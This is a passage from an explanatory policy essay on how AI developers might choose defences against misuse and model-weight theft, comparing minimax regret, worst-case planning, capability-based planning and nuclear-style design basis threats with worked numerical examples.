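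In Brown and Cox's version, the attacker wants only to succeed, but can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, and otherwise he turns to A. Protecting only B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both lightly saves 576,000. If he can't investigate either target, protecting B heavily is best. If he can investigate both, there is a 28 per cent chance that he learns neither attack would work and gives up. Brown and Cox conclude that defenders can sometimes reduce the threat by revealing credible information about their defences. An AI developer could do this by publishing how quickly it catches people who return after a ban, though some of them might then switch to a rival.

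A defender who uses the game must still estimate the attacker's intent. With the same table, the right defence depends on whether the attacker wants deaths or merely a success, and on what he can find out. A developer can calculate an extortion gang's best response fairly well, because the gang wants money and most of its costs can be measured in money. This would be much harder for the three people who want to cause mass harm, since their motives may be confused and they may not choose the most effective method.

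### Rules that need less knowledge of intent

Several rules let a developer choose a defence without estimating how likely an attempt is. The simplest is to plan for the worst case. Brown and Cox recommend a refined version: the defender lists all the attack probabilities that fit what it knows, finds each defence's highest expected loss across them, and chooses the defence for which that loss is lowest. Their rule gives more weight to the worst possibility than army planning does.

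Another rule is *minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result the developer could have achieved if it had known the truth. Under this rule, the developer chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose the developer has $10 million to divide between the espionage and biology safeguards described earlier. It doesn't know whether to expect a biological attempt once every 1,000, 100 or 10 years. The table shows how much each choice reduces yearly risk, in millions of dollars.

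| Use of the money | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 10 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on espionage | 30 | 30 | 30 | 170 |
| All on biology | 2 | 20 | 200 | 28 |
| Half on each | 12 | 28 | 190 | 18 |

A developer that trusted its middle estimate of one attempt per century would spend everything on espionage, while one that planned for the worst case would spend everything on biology. A developer using minimax regret would divide the money between the two, because that choice is never more than $18 million worse than the best one. A developer that considered the three rates equally likely would also divide it, since this removes $77 million of risk on average, compared with $74 million for biology alone.

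Minimax regret requires a range of possible attempt rates, but not their probabilities. If the developer also considers one biological attempt per year possible, dividing the money could turn out $190 million worse than spending it all on biology, so the rule now favours biology. Worst-case planning is even more sensitive to the range, because somebody can always imagine a worse case. Both rules therefore require a judgement about which rates are believable, which is partly a judgement about intent. Neither requires a precise estimate, though, and the developer can use both to see when the choice depends on one extreme assumption.

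*Capability-based planning* avoids ranking adversaries. Planners instead list what they must be able to do in many different situations, then choose the mix of capabilities that performs reasonably well across them within a budget. The US Defense Department adopted this approach in 2001, when it decided to focus on how an enemy might fight rather than on who the enemy would be or where the war would happen.

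For an AI developer, these capabilities might include linking accounts that belong to one adversary, cutting off a stolen key within an hour, and warning victims the same day. If better account-linking reduced the total loss from each of the three example campaigns by 10 per cent, it would save $15 million a year at the lowest biological rate, $24 million at the middle rate and $114 million at the highest. Spending the whole budget against one campaign can prevent more loss if the developer guesses the rate correctly, but account-linking is useful at every rate and may also help against unlisted campaigns.

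Planners using this approach have trouble deciding how many capabilities are enough, because almost any capability is useful in some situation and they can justify a very long list. They may also neglect a rare campaign that needs its own defence. For example, account-linking would do little against three people who share one account and ask only a few dangerous questions, so the developer would still need a biology classifier.

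### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators instead set a fixed standard, called a *design basis threat*, which describes the adversary that a protected site must be able to withstand. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets it for commercial power plants. The public version describes well-trained, determined attackers who may have help from an insider, use vehicle bombs on land or water, or attack computer systems. Details such as their numbers and weapons are secret. The Commission tests each plant's guards with mock assaults at least once every three years.

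Under a design basis threat, the operator has to show that it could stop a specified adversary. It doesn't have to estimate the probability of an attack or compare it with other risks. The regulator decides which adversaries to include, using intelligence about what real groups want and can do. This makes a public body, rather than the company, responsible for judging intent. The public body has better access to secret information and doesn't profit from a low standard.

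Political and commercial pressure can still affect the standard. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office examined how the Commission had revised the standard after the 2001 attacks. The Commission's staff had removed some weapons from the draft after the nuclear industry objected. The auditors warned that this made the standard appear to be based on what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against, rather than on the terrorist threat.

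A fixed standard for which adversaries an operator must defend against also requires someone else to deal with stronger ones. American rules don't require nuclear plant operators to defend against attacks by an enemy of the United States, which are the government's responsibility. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission updated the threat that plants must defend against in 2007, it left out deliberate crashes by large aircraft and relied mainly on other federal agencies to prevent them. An operator can then say exactly where its duty ends, and the public knows whom to hold responsible for the rest.

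AI developers have only part of this arrangement, since the EU's Code of Practice leaves each company to name the adversaries it should withstand. A regulator could instead require developers to protect the weights of their most capable models against operations in RAND's OC3 or OC4 categories, and test that protection with mock attacks. A developer can already state that it doesn't expect to stop an OC5 operation, but saying so doesn't oblige any government to stop one on its behalf.

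The method suits weight theft better than misuse. A thief has to get past the developer's defences, much as an attacker has to get into the plant, and a red team can test those defences. An adversary who wants to misuse a model can switch to another model if one developer's safeguards hold, so a standard for misuse would have to cover every developer with a comparable model. A regulator could base the standard on one of Zhang's profiles, such as three people with $40,000 and six months, and require that no model help them past the hardest steps towards a biological weapon. The regulator couldn't enforce that standard on weights that people had already downloaded.

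A design basis threat also gives a developer no reason to do more than the minimum, and it doesn't help the developer rank campaigns that fall within the standard. A developer could use it to set minimum protections against the few harms that would be hardest to reverse, then spend the rest of its budget wherever the next dollar reduces risk the most. For the remaining campaigns, rough groups probably reflect the evidence more accurately than a numbered list. With the figures at the start of this section, a developer can confidently rank espionage above fraud, but it has no good basis for ranking espionage above or below the biological campaign.
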